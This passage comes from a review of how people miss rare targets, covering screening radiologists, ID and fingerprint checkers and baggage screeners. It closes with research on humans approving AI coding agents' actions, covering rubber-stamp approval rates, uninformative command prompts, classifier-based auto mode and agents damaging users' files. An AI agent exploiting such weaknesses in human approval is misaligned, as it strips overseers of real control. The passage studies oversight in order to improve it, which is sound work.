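| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference. In 30 of the centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but the result was the same in the 16 centres where the second reader could not. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their images read as planned.

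Despite its size, the trial was a weak test of whether readers tire. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 30% in the second, and that the two readers' misses are independent. If they read in the same order, together they miss 4% of the early cancers and 9% of the late ones, or 6.5% overall. If they read in opposite orders, together they miss 6%. With cancer in 1% of women, reading in opposite orders would catch one extra cancer per 20,000 women. The researchers had planned the trial to detect one extra per 2,000. By the same reasoning, a gain that large would require the miss rate to rise by more than 30 percentage points between the two halves.

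The change in detection during a batch is better evidence. The odds that a reader would find a cancer were nearly the same for the 40th woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048), so a fall in the odds of more than about 7% is unlikely. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had not planned this analysis. They note that 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, about as long as a vigilance decrement usually takes to develop fully.

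### Fewer recalls as the session goes on

In practice, many readers go through several batches without a break. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's time stamps to reconstruct these longer sessions, counting any gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions as a break. They also obtained records of cancers that women developed in the three years after screening, to estimate how many cancers the readers had missed.

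Recalls fell steadily as the session continued. After adjusting for the women's ages and whether they had attended before, the researchers estimated that readers recalled 4.66% of women at the start, 3.69% at the 100th woman and 3.24% at the 200th. Readers also got faster, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55. Cancer detection did not fall significantly, and neither did the share of all cancers that readers found.

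Readers had become stricter, and their criterion rose without a matching change in d′. At the start of a session, a reader recalls some women with very faint signs of abnormality, few of whom have cancer. A reader who stops recalling these women avoids many false alarms and misses few additional cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the pattern with Wolfe and Van Wert's model of rare-target search. They propose that time on the task, like rarity, makes people demand more evidence and stop looking sooner.

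An earlier study of 610,104 women in the Norwegian programme found that readers' cancer detection fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, or 5%, over the first 100 cases. False recalls fell by 10 per 1,000, or about 50 for each cancer no longer found. The researchers could not rule out that readers had put difficult cases aside for later. The English researchers could check for this because the software recorded when readers moved a case.

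The English and Norwegian results are closer than they look. The English odds ratio was 0.998 for every five additional women, or a fall in the odds of about 4% over 100 women, with a 95% confidence interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. The English study did not find a statistically reliable loss, but its results are compatible with one as large as Norway's. Over 200 women, the interval allows a fall of about 21%.

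Any loss of detection in the first hour or two is therefore small, and much smaller than in Mackworth's clock test. This could be because a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, and readers set their own pace and take breaks when they want.

Laboratory results do not always match clinical results, even when the images are medical. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* reports that, in the three largest studies it examined, readers gave abnormal cases lower scores as the session went on. The test sets contained far more abnormal cases than readers see in a clinic, so readers who began by expecting the usual proportion had reason to change their criterion. They also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

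None of this contradicts Evans and colleagues, because cancers were rare from the start of each session to its end.

### What a second reader adds

Double reading is recommended in European screening programmes and preferred in Australia, but rarely used in the United States. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 screening examinations in which the second reader did not know the first reader's decision. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer.

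The second reader therefore found 12% of all the cancers detected. Each of these extra cancers came with about 6.5 false alarms, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first reader found.

When the two readers disagree, English centres pass the case to a third reader or a group. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* reports how this affected recalls for 401,682 women at 22 centres.

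| | Women at their first screening | Women screened before |
|---|---|---|
| First reader would recall | 9.57% | 3.90% |
| Second reader would recall | 8.86% | 3.61% |
| Recalled after any disagreement was settled | 7.52% | 3.01% |

The final recall rate was lower than either reader's own rate, because the third opinion often went against recall. The procedure can therefore give a second chance to find a cancer without recalling more women than a single reader would, as long as the people settling disagreements don't dismiss the cancers that only one reader saw.

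Double reading is less suited to catching misses caused by rarity. Both readers work at the same low prevalence, so both are likely to be strict about calling a case abnormal and tend to miss the same doubtful cases. In Wolfe's laboratory experiments, pairs of searchers did not overcome the low-prevalence effect. A second approver who sees the same stream of mostly harmless proposals would have the same problem.

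### Planted cancers

In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Weijia Chen and Piers Howe tested whether planted cases could replace the second reader. Participants looked for simulated tumours under two protocols designed to require about the same amount of work. Under double screening, 4% of images contained a target. Two people examined each image independently, and a third settled disagreements. Under the alternative, only one person examined each image at first, which left time for many extra images that always contained a target. These catch trials raised the overall prevalence to 44%. Participants knew about the catch trials and received feedback on them. A reviewer checked the targets they reported on ordinary images.

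In the first experiment, where the target was a faint letter T, catch trials probably led people to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms. With catch trials, they took 22.8 seconds to answer "absent", compared with 13.5 seconds under double screening. The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe concluded that the method was not worth trying in a clinic.

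The feedback may have contributed to the false alarms, as feedback did in Kunar and colleagues' mammogram experiment. It came only on images with a target, so people never learned when they had raised a false alarm. Chen and Howe's participants were mostly students, and only seven pairs served as the initial readers, so the experiments cannot show how radiologists would respond. Planted cases could still be useful for checking readers, and Evans and colleagues suggest making their method a routine part of quality control.

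### Software that sorts the cases

In Sweden's MASAI trial, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For high scores, the software marked the suspicious areas. The comparison group had ordinary double reading without the software.

In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening, and in 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported the interval cancers from the two years after screening.

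| | With the software | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with 83 more recalls. The rate of interval cancers per woman was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial is good evidence that the software did not greatly increase missed cancers, but it does not establish that the software reduced them. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused symptoms.

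Nora Eisemann and colleagues published a larger German study in 2025 that supports the same conclusion. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used software and 5.7 when they did not, and they recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. The study was not randomised, and the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of cases may have differed.

Sorting changes how rare cancer is in each pile. Suppose 6.4 women in 1,000 have a cancer, and the software puts 8% of examinations, containing 85% of the cancers, in the high-risk pile. About one in 15 examinations in that pile will show cancer, compared with about one in 960 in the other pile. The high-risk pile gets more attention, and people search better at its higher prevalence, but cancer is about six times rarer in the low-risk pile than in the unsorted examinations. The same change in prevalence would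 occur if a filter picked out an AI agent's suspicious proposals before a human approver saw them.

The trial's total for interval cancers combines both piles, so better detection in one could hide more misses in the other. Older research on computer-aided detection, in which a program marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, suggests that this is worth checking. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues tested British readers on mammograms that included an unusually large number of cancers the program had not marked. Readers who saw the program's output found fewer of these cancers than a similar group who read the same images without it. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that the image was normal. That is reasonable when the program rarely misses a cancer, but it makes readers less likely to catch the ones it does miss.

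## Matching faces and fingerprints when mismatches are rare

An officer who compares a traveller with a passport photograph has both faces in view and only has to decide whether they belong to the same person, so no search is needed. The target is a mismatch, so a miss means accepting an impostor and a false alarm means rejecting a genuine traveller. If people missed rare targets only because they stopped searching too soon, rarity should hardly matter here. Any effect of rarity would have to come mostly from the criterion for answering "different".

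The test is imperfect, because people can also stop comparing two faces before they have checked the ears or the chin. *Understanding face matching* reports that researchers have made little progress towards a theory of how people compare unfamiliar faces. Face matching is also hard when mismatches are common. Davis, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, note that error rates of at least 20% are common even with two high-quality close-up photographs.

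### Accepting rare impostors

Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, showed people pairs of photographs taken about a year and a half apart on average. Mismatches made up 10% of the pairs for some people and 50% for others. People accepted a far larger share of the mismatches when they were rare. Later papers give slightly different figures for this rise, with Davis and colleagues reporting an increase from 20% to 45% and Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, reporting one from 25% to nearly 50%.

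Papesh and Goldinger then tried three remedies. They let people correct their previous answer, asked them to confirm every decision by saying how certain they were, and offered a second look at each pair. The effect persisted each time. Corrections had helped in Fleck and Mitroff's tool search, but someone who mistakes an impostor for the passport's owner has no reason to change the answer.

People answered faster when they accepted a mismatch than when they caught one, which suggests that they had looked less carefully. But a second look did not help, so haste was probably not the main cause.

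According to Caruso and colleagues, Papesh, Heisick and Warner found the low-prevalence effect only when people learned whether their answers were right, and concluded that this feedback had taught people how rare mismatches were (*The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, 2018). In *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson add that warnings and short bursts of frequent mismatches have also failed to remove the bias towards accepting faces. Similar bursts did help newly trained baggage officers, at least for the next set of images.

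*You shall not pass*, a 2020 study by Dawn Weatherford and four other researchers, showed that people make more errors on the rarer kind of pair, whether matches or mismatches, even when it makes up 20% of the total. The researchers estimate that fewer than 1% of real passengers present a fake ID, so they think their experiments understate the problem. In two further experiments, they reduced the rarer kind to 10% of pairs and used photographs taken further apart in time. The effect grew as the photographs became older, and feedback made it worse.

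### Experiments that found no effect, or the opposite

In 2010, Markus Bindemann and colleagues reported that people detected mismatches equally well whether 2% or 50% of the pairs of faces were mismatched. The result held when people sorted cards and could look at every face repeatedly, and when they had little time to look. But someone who compares 100 pairs at 2% prevalence sees only two mismatches, so the comparison may be imprecise.

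*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites another experiment, by Baker and Bindemann, in which performance did not differ significantly with the frequency of mismatches. Participants did shift their criterion toward answering "match" when matches were more common. That shift should add some misses, so the nonsignificant result may be partly due to imprecise estimates.

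Davis and colleagues suggest that Bindemann's group found no effect because it used photographs taken on the same day, in which the same person looks much alike. An officer's task is usually harder because honest travellers have aged, gained weight or grown a beard since their photograph was taken, so the officer can mistake a rare impostor for someone whose face has changed. But the first experiment in *You shall not pass* also used same-day photographs and still found an effect, so the photographs can't be the whole explanation.

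What people know about how common mismatches are may matter more. In their first experiment, Davis and colleagues asked 452 people of typical ability and 317 with exceptional ability to judge 50 pairs. They didn't tell anyone how common mismatches were and gave no feedback until the end. People of typical ability rejected a larger share of the mismatches when 10% of pairs were mismatches than when 50% were, the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. In an 80-trial test with passport photographs, people also became more likely to answer "mismatch" when impostors were rare.

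This resembles the widening category in Levari and colleagues' experiments, which also gave no feedback.

In their second experiment, Davis and colleagues told 841 people with fairly good face recognition which kind of pair would be more common, or that the two kinds would be about equally common.

| Share of pairs that were mismatches | Mismatches accepted | Genuine pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
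| 10% | 15% | 19% |
| 50% | 14% | 20% |
| 90% | 11% | 30% |

Davis and colleagues describe this as the expected low-prevalence effect, but it appears mainly in the last row, where genuine pairs were rare and people rejected more of them. Making mismatches rare hardly changed how often people accepted them. The figure for rare mismatches is less reliable than the number of participants suggests, because everyone in that group judged the same five mismatched pairs. Davis and colleagues added the 50% group later, at the request of the journal's reviewers, so the comparison with it was not fully randomised.

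Feedback is the better-supported explanation for the conflict. Telling people that the target was rare had little effect without feedback, as with the drivers in Kosovicheva and colleagues' road experiments.

Session length could matter too. Alenezi et al. (2015) describe an earlier experiment in which people compared 1,000 pairs of faces, half of them mismatches, in 25 blocks. People became worse at telling faces apart over time, but feedback after each pair helped them stay accurate. Feedback may therefore help over a long session when mismatches are common, yet lead people to accept more impostors when mismatches are rare. Davis and colleagues used only 50 pairs and Weatherford and colleagues 100, so neither experiment tested the combined effect of rare mismatches and a long session.

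### People who check identities for a living

Weatherford and colleagues tested whether experience protects people who check IDs at work. Each participant compared 100 pairs of faces online, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were mismatches. The first experiment paired a photograph with an image on a US state ID card. The other two paired a looping video of a person turning their head with a passport photograph. In each experiment, some participants received no feedback, some saw after every answer whether it was right, and some received another form of feedback.

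| Experiment | People without screening experience | Professional screeners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 24 |
| 2 | 441 | 273 |
| 3 | 949 | 525 |

These are the numbers recruited, before Weatherford and colleagues excluded a few people who ignored the instructions.

The first experiment was too small to show much about professionals, since it divided 24 of them among nine combinations of prevalence and feedback. The larger experiments split the professionals into bar staff and people who control access to places, such as police officers and security guards. Bar staff did not miss fewer fake IDs, although Weatherford and colleagues thought they might because they expected bar staff to see more of them. In all three experiments, professionals showed the low-prevalence effect much as other people did.

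Years of experience, days of training and time spent checking IDs on a typical shift didn't predict how many mismatches professionals accepted. Their jobs didn't make them worse either, although Weatherford and colleagues had thought that years of seeing mostly genuine documents might. People seem to set their criterion based on the task in front of them. Professionals may also have treated the online test as separate from their work, in which case it is weaker evidence of how they behave at a door or a border.

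Prevalence accounted for 19% to 33% of the relevant variation in the criterion, depending on the experiment. Its effect depended strongly on feedback, as in Papesh and colleagues' work. Weatherford and colleagues also asked people to review the pair after answering and consider the similarities or differences between the faces, but this didn't reliably reduce the effect.

Sensitivity (d′) also appeared lower when mismatches were rare than when they made up half the pairs. The paper's formula may explain part of this difference. As printed, it counts a person who caught all 10 rare mismatches as catching 80%, and a person who caught all 50 in the balanced condition as catching 96%. Someone who made no errors would therefore have a d′ of about 2.9 with rare mismatches and 3.5 with equal numbers. The formula can't be the full explanation, because it would also lower d′ when matches were rare,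 but in the third experiment sensitivity fell only when mismatches were rare.

One answer in the third experiment's questionnaire did predict errors. Professionals who used digital aids at work accepted about 12 percentage points more mismatches than those who didn't. The aids ranged from tools that check a document's watermarks to software that compares faces with a database. Weatherford and colleagues suggest that once a tool has confirmed that a document is genuine, people may examine the face less closely. An approver could likewise examine a command less closely after an automatic check has passed it as valid. But only about 60 professionals used such aids, and the comparison can't show that the aids caused the errors.

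Mueller and colleagues gave people advice from face recognition software as they matched faces, and told them how accurate the software was. Mismatches made up 10% of the pairs. The advice helped people catch these rare mismatches but could also bias their decisions.

### Passport officers and specialists

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff of the Sydney passport office during working hours. When officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them, they accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs. They were no more accurate than students at a similar task, and no better than the general population on a standard test. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had worked or trained.

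Real impostors may be harder to catch than those in the test. The genuine photographs were only days old, and the researchers chose each false photograph from a small pool of students. A criminal with a large supply of stolen passports could find a closer likeness.

Passport offices also use software that searches a database for an applicant's face and returns a list of similar ones. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports that people made errors on about half of these lists. Officers who checked an average of 60 lists a day did no better than untrained students. In *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, Papesh tested more than 800 notaries, who verify identities before witnessing documents, and they did no better than untrained people either.

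Other results are more favourable to professionals. Weatherford and colleagues describe an experiment by Alice Towler and colleagues in which passport officers did better than novices at comparing photographs. Specialist facial examiners, who train under mentors, also outperform novices, but Davis and colleagues point out that an examiner may spend hours or days on one comparison, which an officer with a queue at the border could not do.

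None of these results shows how rarity affects passport officers. Weatherford and colleagues knew of no earlier published experiment testing the low-prevalence effect on professionals who match faces. Their third experiment included only 17 border patrol officers and 21 airport security workers among 317 people in access security. It is reasonable to expect passport officers to be susceptible, since baggage officers and other ID checkers are, but the size of the effect at a real border is unknown.

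Choosing people with more ability may help more than experience does. Davis and colleagues' first experiment tested **super-recognisers**, people in roughly the top 2% for recognising faces. They accepted 6% of mismatches, compared with 22% for people of typical ability, and their rate didn't change significantly with prevalence. But many scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a prevalence effect to appear. They also had no feedback and no information about how rare mismatches were, so the experiment doesn't show that they would resist the effect under the conditions that usually produce it.

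Davis and colleagues also had some people rate the similarity of three facial features before each answer. In the first experiment, rating the eyebrows, nose and mouth improved accuracy slightly, but the 50 pairs took about 30 minutes instead of 12.

Recognising a face from memory, as a witness does at a police line-up, raises a similar problem. Boudry, Nador and Ramon (2024), in *Determinants of Face Recognition*, found that people were better at spotting learned faces when every set of three photographs contained one than when only half did. But those who saw a learned face in every set couldn't answer "none of these", so some of their advantage may have come from being forced to choose.

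### Fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners also compare two items side by side, often a smudged print from a crime scene and a clear one from a known person. Bethany Growns and Jeff Kukucka reported in 2021 that people miss more matches when matches are rare, and more often match prints from different people when non-matches are rare. The second error can implicate an innocent person, so a workload made up mostly of true matches is also risky.

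Practising fingerprint examiners seem to guard strongly against declaring false matches. In a large accuracy test, only five examiners declared a match between prints from different people, for an overall error rate of 0.1%. By contrast, 85% of examiners wrongly excluded at least one true match, and the overall rate of that error was 7.5%. These overall rates can't show whether either error would change if matches became rarer or more common.

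In the test, having a second examiner judge the same pairs independently caught all the false matches and most of the wrong exclusions. This check may work less well if both examiners are used to the same mix of cases, as with two readers of the same mammograms.

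## Rest breaks, task rotation and shift limits

One response to the vigilance decrement is to take people off the task before their detection falls far. At European airports, people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2016). They must then stop reviewing images for at least 10 minutes.

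### Where the 20-minute limit comes from

The same limit covers hold baggage and cargo, and it applies only while images arrive without interruption. A screener who waits several minutes between bags may stay at the machine longer. A similar rule for approvers would apply only to those who answer a steady stream of requests.

Screeners usually spend the 10 minutes in another checkpoint position, where they help passengers unpack, watch the metal detector or search bags by hand. The regulation doesn't require them to rest. The rule therefore combines rest with task rotation, and any benefit could come from either.

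Buser found no X-ray screening research behind the limit, which dates from before 2000. The limit probably came from laboratory studies of vigilance, in which detection often falls within the first 15 to 30 minutes. That origin is uncertain because Buser's source for it is a conversation with an airport security expert.

Mackworth's clock test supports the general idea, since a half-hour rest between two half-hour watches fully restored his observers' detection. If later rests worked equally well, two people who alternated every half-hour could keep up a long watch without detecting fewer signals. But the result doesn't show that a 10-minute break is long enough, or that people need one after 20 minutes.

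Baggage screening also differs from the clock test in ways that could make a limit less necessary. A screener who looks away for a moment can still inspect the image afterwards, and has to give an answer for every bag. Bottles and other common prohibited items make the work less monotonous.

*Human Factors within the Transportation Security Administration* (Kudrick, Caggiano and Speed, 2015) describes how American officers also rotate between checking documents, directing passengers, operating body scanners, reviewing X-ray images and searching bags. They switch "at somewhat regular intervals" to reduce eye strain, fatigue and mind wandering. The paper, by two agency staff members and a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, does not say how many minutes an officer may spend on each task and reports no experiment comparing different intervals.

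### An hour of screening with and without breaks

Buser's laboratory experiment with 71 professional screeners, which also measured the low-prevalence effect, tested the European limit. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, while the other screened for 60 minutes without a break. Everyone had up to 12 seconds per image and learned immediately whether they had handled each threat correctly, as they would with projected threats at work.

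| Measure | From the first 20 minutes to the second | From the second 20 minutes to the third |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| False alarms, threats in 12.5% of bags | Fell | No reliable change |
| False alarms, threats in 50% of bags | Rose | No reliable change |
| Sensitivity (dₐ) | Rose slightly | No reliable change |
| Time spent on harmless bags | Fell | Fell again |

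Breaks had no reliable effect on hits, false alarms or sensitivity. False alarms changed because screeners adjusted to how common threats were, and the small rise in sensitivity may be a warm-up effect. Screeners kept getting faster throughout the hour, but this did not measurably reduce their detection.

The screeners without breaks did report more distress on a questionnaire afterwards. Buser suggests this distress could affect their performance in the long run, which a one-hour test would not reveal.

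The experiment could have missed a small benefit from breaks. When threats were rarer, Buser's measure of detection used only about a dozen threats per screener in each 20-minute period, so one miss changed that screener's hit rate by about 8 percentage points. The test of whether sensitivity changed differently in the two groups came fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.088). Threats were also far more common in the experiment than at an airport, and missing one had no consequences.

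Buser describes two other laboratory experiments on baggage screening. In 2007, Ghylin and colleagues had professional screeners work for four hours and compared their performance from hour to hour. Hits, false alarms and response times fell after the first hour, but sensitivity did not change significantly. This suggests that screeners became less willing to report a threat rather than worse at recognising one. Because the study compared whole hours, it cannot show what happens around the 20-minute mark.

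In 2019, Chavaillaz and colleagues gave students an hour of simulated screening. One group took 5-minute breaks every 20 minutes, another took 10-minute breaks every 20 minutes, and a third took breaks whenever they liked. There was no detectable difference in performance between the three schedules. All three groups could rest, so the experiment provides little evidence about working without breaks.

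### Four months at an airport

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) then tested longer sessions with real passengers' bags in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. They randomly assigned screeners at an international airport to two groups. One group could screen for up to 60 minutes, stopping earlier if tired, while the control group kept to the usual 20 minutes. Both worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The national aviation authority allowed the study on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped at once if security was at risk.

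The researchers analysed 22 screeners from the longer-session group and 19 from the control group, who together reviewed 436,512 images over 18 weeks. They measured hit rates using fictional threats that software projected onto about 2% of the images.

| | Up to 60 minutes | About 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Projected threats detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
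| Bags rejected | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

None of the differences in performance was statistically significant. But the standard deviation of screeners' hit rates was about 7 percentage points, so a comparison of 41 people could easily miss a true difference of up to about 4 points. The comparison was also between 35-minute and 21-minute sessions, because few people in the first group worked the full hour.

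The researchers looked for a decline within the longer sessions too, but found one only when screeners were reviewing many images per minute. The next table converts their model's estimates into percentages for a typical screener between noon and 2 p.m. "Early" and "late" are one standard deviation before and after the average moment in a session, and low and high load are one standard deviation below and above the average number of images per minute.

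| Load | Threats detected, early | Threats detected, late | Bags rejected, early | Bags rejected, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| Average | 87% | 85% | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| High | 87% | 81% | 11.4% | 10.4% |

The fall at average load was not statistically significant. At high load, screeners detected fewer threats, rejected fewer bags and decided faster as the session went on. (The paper's text gives this effect's coefficient the wrong sign, but its odds ratio and conclusions agree with the table.) Buser and colleagues suggest that busy screeners save effort by speeding up and answering "threat" less often. They could not confirm that the criterion had changed, because a rejected bag might have contained a real prohibited item and so not been a false alarm.

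High load may not have caused the whole decline. Buser and colleagues measured load as the number of images a screener had reviewed per minute. That number rises when the queue grows, but also when the screener hurries, and a screener who hurries will probably miss more threats. They expect that preventing periods of high load would improve the overall hit rate very little, because only 15% of images came from such periods.

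An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez, published in 2016, found a similar pattern in four months of data from an Australian airport. Hit rates stayed level over sessions of up to 30 minutes when screeners reviewed 5.4 images a minute or fewer, but fell at higher speeds. Buser's thesis gives a loss of about 2 percentage points, while a paper by Buser and colleagues reports a fall from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. If the paper's figures are right, most of the loss came after 20 minutes, when the European rule requires a break.

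Screeners in Buser and colleagues' study could stop when they wanted, which could hide a decline because tired screeners can leave and only the more alert ones remain. The effect was probably limited, since screeners said they had ended only 129 of the 1,170 longer sessions for reasons of their own.

The screeners in the longer-session group reported more engagement than the control group, but no more distress or worry. They may have liked being able to choose when to stop, or enjoyed being part of a study. The fifteen who completed a survey at the end said, on average, that screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that the ideal session was about 32 minutes.

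Buser and colleagues conclude that airports could extend sessions to 30 or 40 minutes if results are similar in other remote screening rooms and then at ordinary checkpoints. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues point out in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* that checkpoint screeners also have to deal with noise and social stress. A schedule that works in a quiet room may therefore not work at a checkpoint.

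### Short breaks and what people do in them

Breaks have mostly improved performance in the other detection tasks that Buser reviews, but the benefit depends on the task's type, difficulty and duration.

In 2011, Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras proposed that even a brief change of task could prevent the decline in detection. They suggested that people gradually stop keeping the goal of watching in mind, much as they stop noticing a constant sensation, and that dropping the goal for a moment restores it. Their observers did a visual vigilance task while keeping some digits in memory. Detection fell steeply among those who recalled the digits only at the end, but not among those who also recalled them occasionally during the task. If the decline came from exhausted mental resources, this extra work should have made it worse.

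William Helton and Paul Russell disputed this explanation. In 2012 they reported that brief mental breaks did not reliably protect performance. In 2015 they found that complete rest during an interruption restored performance better than other tasks did.

This disagreement matters for the European rule, which counts any work other than reviewing images as a break. If Ariga and Lleras are right, ten minutes of helping passengers should work as well as ten minutes of rest, and much shorter changes of task might be enough. If Helton and Russell are right, screeners would recover better by doing nothing. However, their experiments used simple displays, and Buser's screeners showed no loss of detection to recover from.

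### Rotation is not the same as rest

Neither of Buser's studies can separate the effect of rest from the effect of task rotation. In the laboratory, one group took breaks and the other kept screening, and nobody switched to other checkpoint work. In the field study, screeners from both groups either took a break or moved to another position after each session. Measuring the effect of rotation would require three groups: one that continued screening, one that rested, and one that did another checkpoint job for the same length of time.

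Rotation has a drawback that rest does not. Kudrick and colleagues point out that officers differ greatly in how well they read X-ray images, even after years of experience. If everyone rotates through every position, poor readers spend as much time at the X-ray machine as good ones.

The field study gives an idea of the size of this loss. Differences between screeners explained about 10% of the variation in whether they caught a projected threat, while session length, load, time of day and the date together explained less than 2%. After allowing for chance, screeners' true hit rates probably had a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. If so, the better half of the screeners would have an average hit rate about 5 points above that of all screeners.

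That is about as large as the decline at high load, and it would apply to every bag. But an airport that used only the better half of its screeners would need them to spend twice as long at the machine. Some of them might have high hit rates because they reject more bags, so a manager would have to check their false alarms before choosing them.

### Staffing one post for eight hours

If a single X-ray machine runs for eight hours with a steady flow of bags, the 20-minute limit divides the day into 24 stints. Someone who takes only the minimum 10-minute break after each stint can do 16, so the machine needs more than one screener.

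Two reviewers can cover the post by taking turns. Each does 12 stints, or four hours at the screen, with 20 minutes away from it between stints. Neither can take a half-hour meal break, because the other would have to review images for 30 minutes without stopping. The post therefore needs a third person for part of the day.

Airports can use staff more efficiently by sharing them between machines. If each reviewer screens for 20 minutes and then spends 10 minutes away from the screen, three reviewers can keep two machines running. The table gives the minimum number of reviewers for different limits on screening time, assuming the same 10 minutes away and not counting time for meals or changing places.

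| Limit | Stints at one post in 8 hours | Reviewers for 1 post | Reviewers for 12 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 24 | 2 | 18 |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| 40 minutes | 12 | 2 | 15 |

At a single post, a longer limit reduces the number of handovers but not the number of reviewers needed. With 12 posts, a 40-minute limit reduces the number of reviewers needed from 18 to 15. The reduction is larger when screeners work in a remote room, because they lose time walking to and from the checkpoint at every change. Under any of these limits, an airport can use screeners' time away from the screen for other work.

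### What breaks leave unchanged

A break can restore attention, and it may also reverse a rise in the criterion during a session, such as the one that led breast-screening readers to recall fewer women as they went on. But targets are still rare after the break, so people return to the conditions that made them reluctant to report one.

Buser's laboratory experiment varied both breaks and prevalence, so it could test whether breaks change the effect of prevalence. Screeners had a higher criterion when threats were rarer, and the difference was about the same with or without ten-minute breaks. Their adjustment to prevalence over the hour also followed the same course in both groups, so the breaks did not make them forget how rare threats were.

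Rarity may also reduce detection more than time on task does. In Wolfe and colleagues' 2005 tool search, the miss rate was 23 percentage points higher at 1% prevalence than at 50%. The largest drop in detection that Buser and colleagues report from the Australian airport was 7 points, over half an hour at high speed. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but even a schedule that prevented all of the decline over time would leave most of the misses in a search like Wolfe's.

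The same limit applies to anyone reviewing rare targets. If a break changes neither a reviewer's sensitivity nor their criterion, they will miss the same share of targets right after the break as right before it.

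## What has been measured when people approve AI agents' actions

Research on people who approve AI agents' actions is much newer than research on baggage screeners or radiologists, and most of it concerns programmers.

### What an approver sees

When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent reads the project's files, edits some of them and runs commands to test the result. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system that can do anything from listing files to deleting them.

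How well people can judge a request depends on the information it includes. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, people often see a preview of the changed lines when an agent asks to edit a file. For commands, most products show only the raw command on a single line. Some products display "Allow this action?" without any context.

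Approvers can't always tell from a raw command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever the script contains. Reading that line carefully doesn't help an approver tell a harmful script from a harmless one, so being more cautious would add false alarms.

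People who approve agents' actions face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). One programmer interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the approver is usually also the user, who has their own work to finish. Unlike a baggage screener, whose job is inspection, a programmer is trying to get a program working, and each request interrupts that work.

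Companies have responded by asking people for approval less often. One method is to run the agent in a sandbox, where it can act without permission because it can't reach anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites a report from Anthropic that its sandbox cut the number of approval requests by 84%. In August 2026 Anthropic also made "auto mode" the default for individual and small-team subscribers to Claude Code. In this mode an AI classifier checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

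Agents that operate a computer by clicking through screens can leave the person with even less to do. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched an agent use websites with manipulative designs. Letting the playback continue counted as approval, and people had to skip ahead to disagree. An observer whose attention lapsed therefore counted as approving whatever the agent did.

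### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company's August 2026 article puts the figure at 97% without explaining the difference, which could come from a change in users' behaviour, in the requests or in the way Anthropic counted them.

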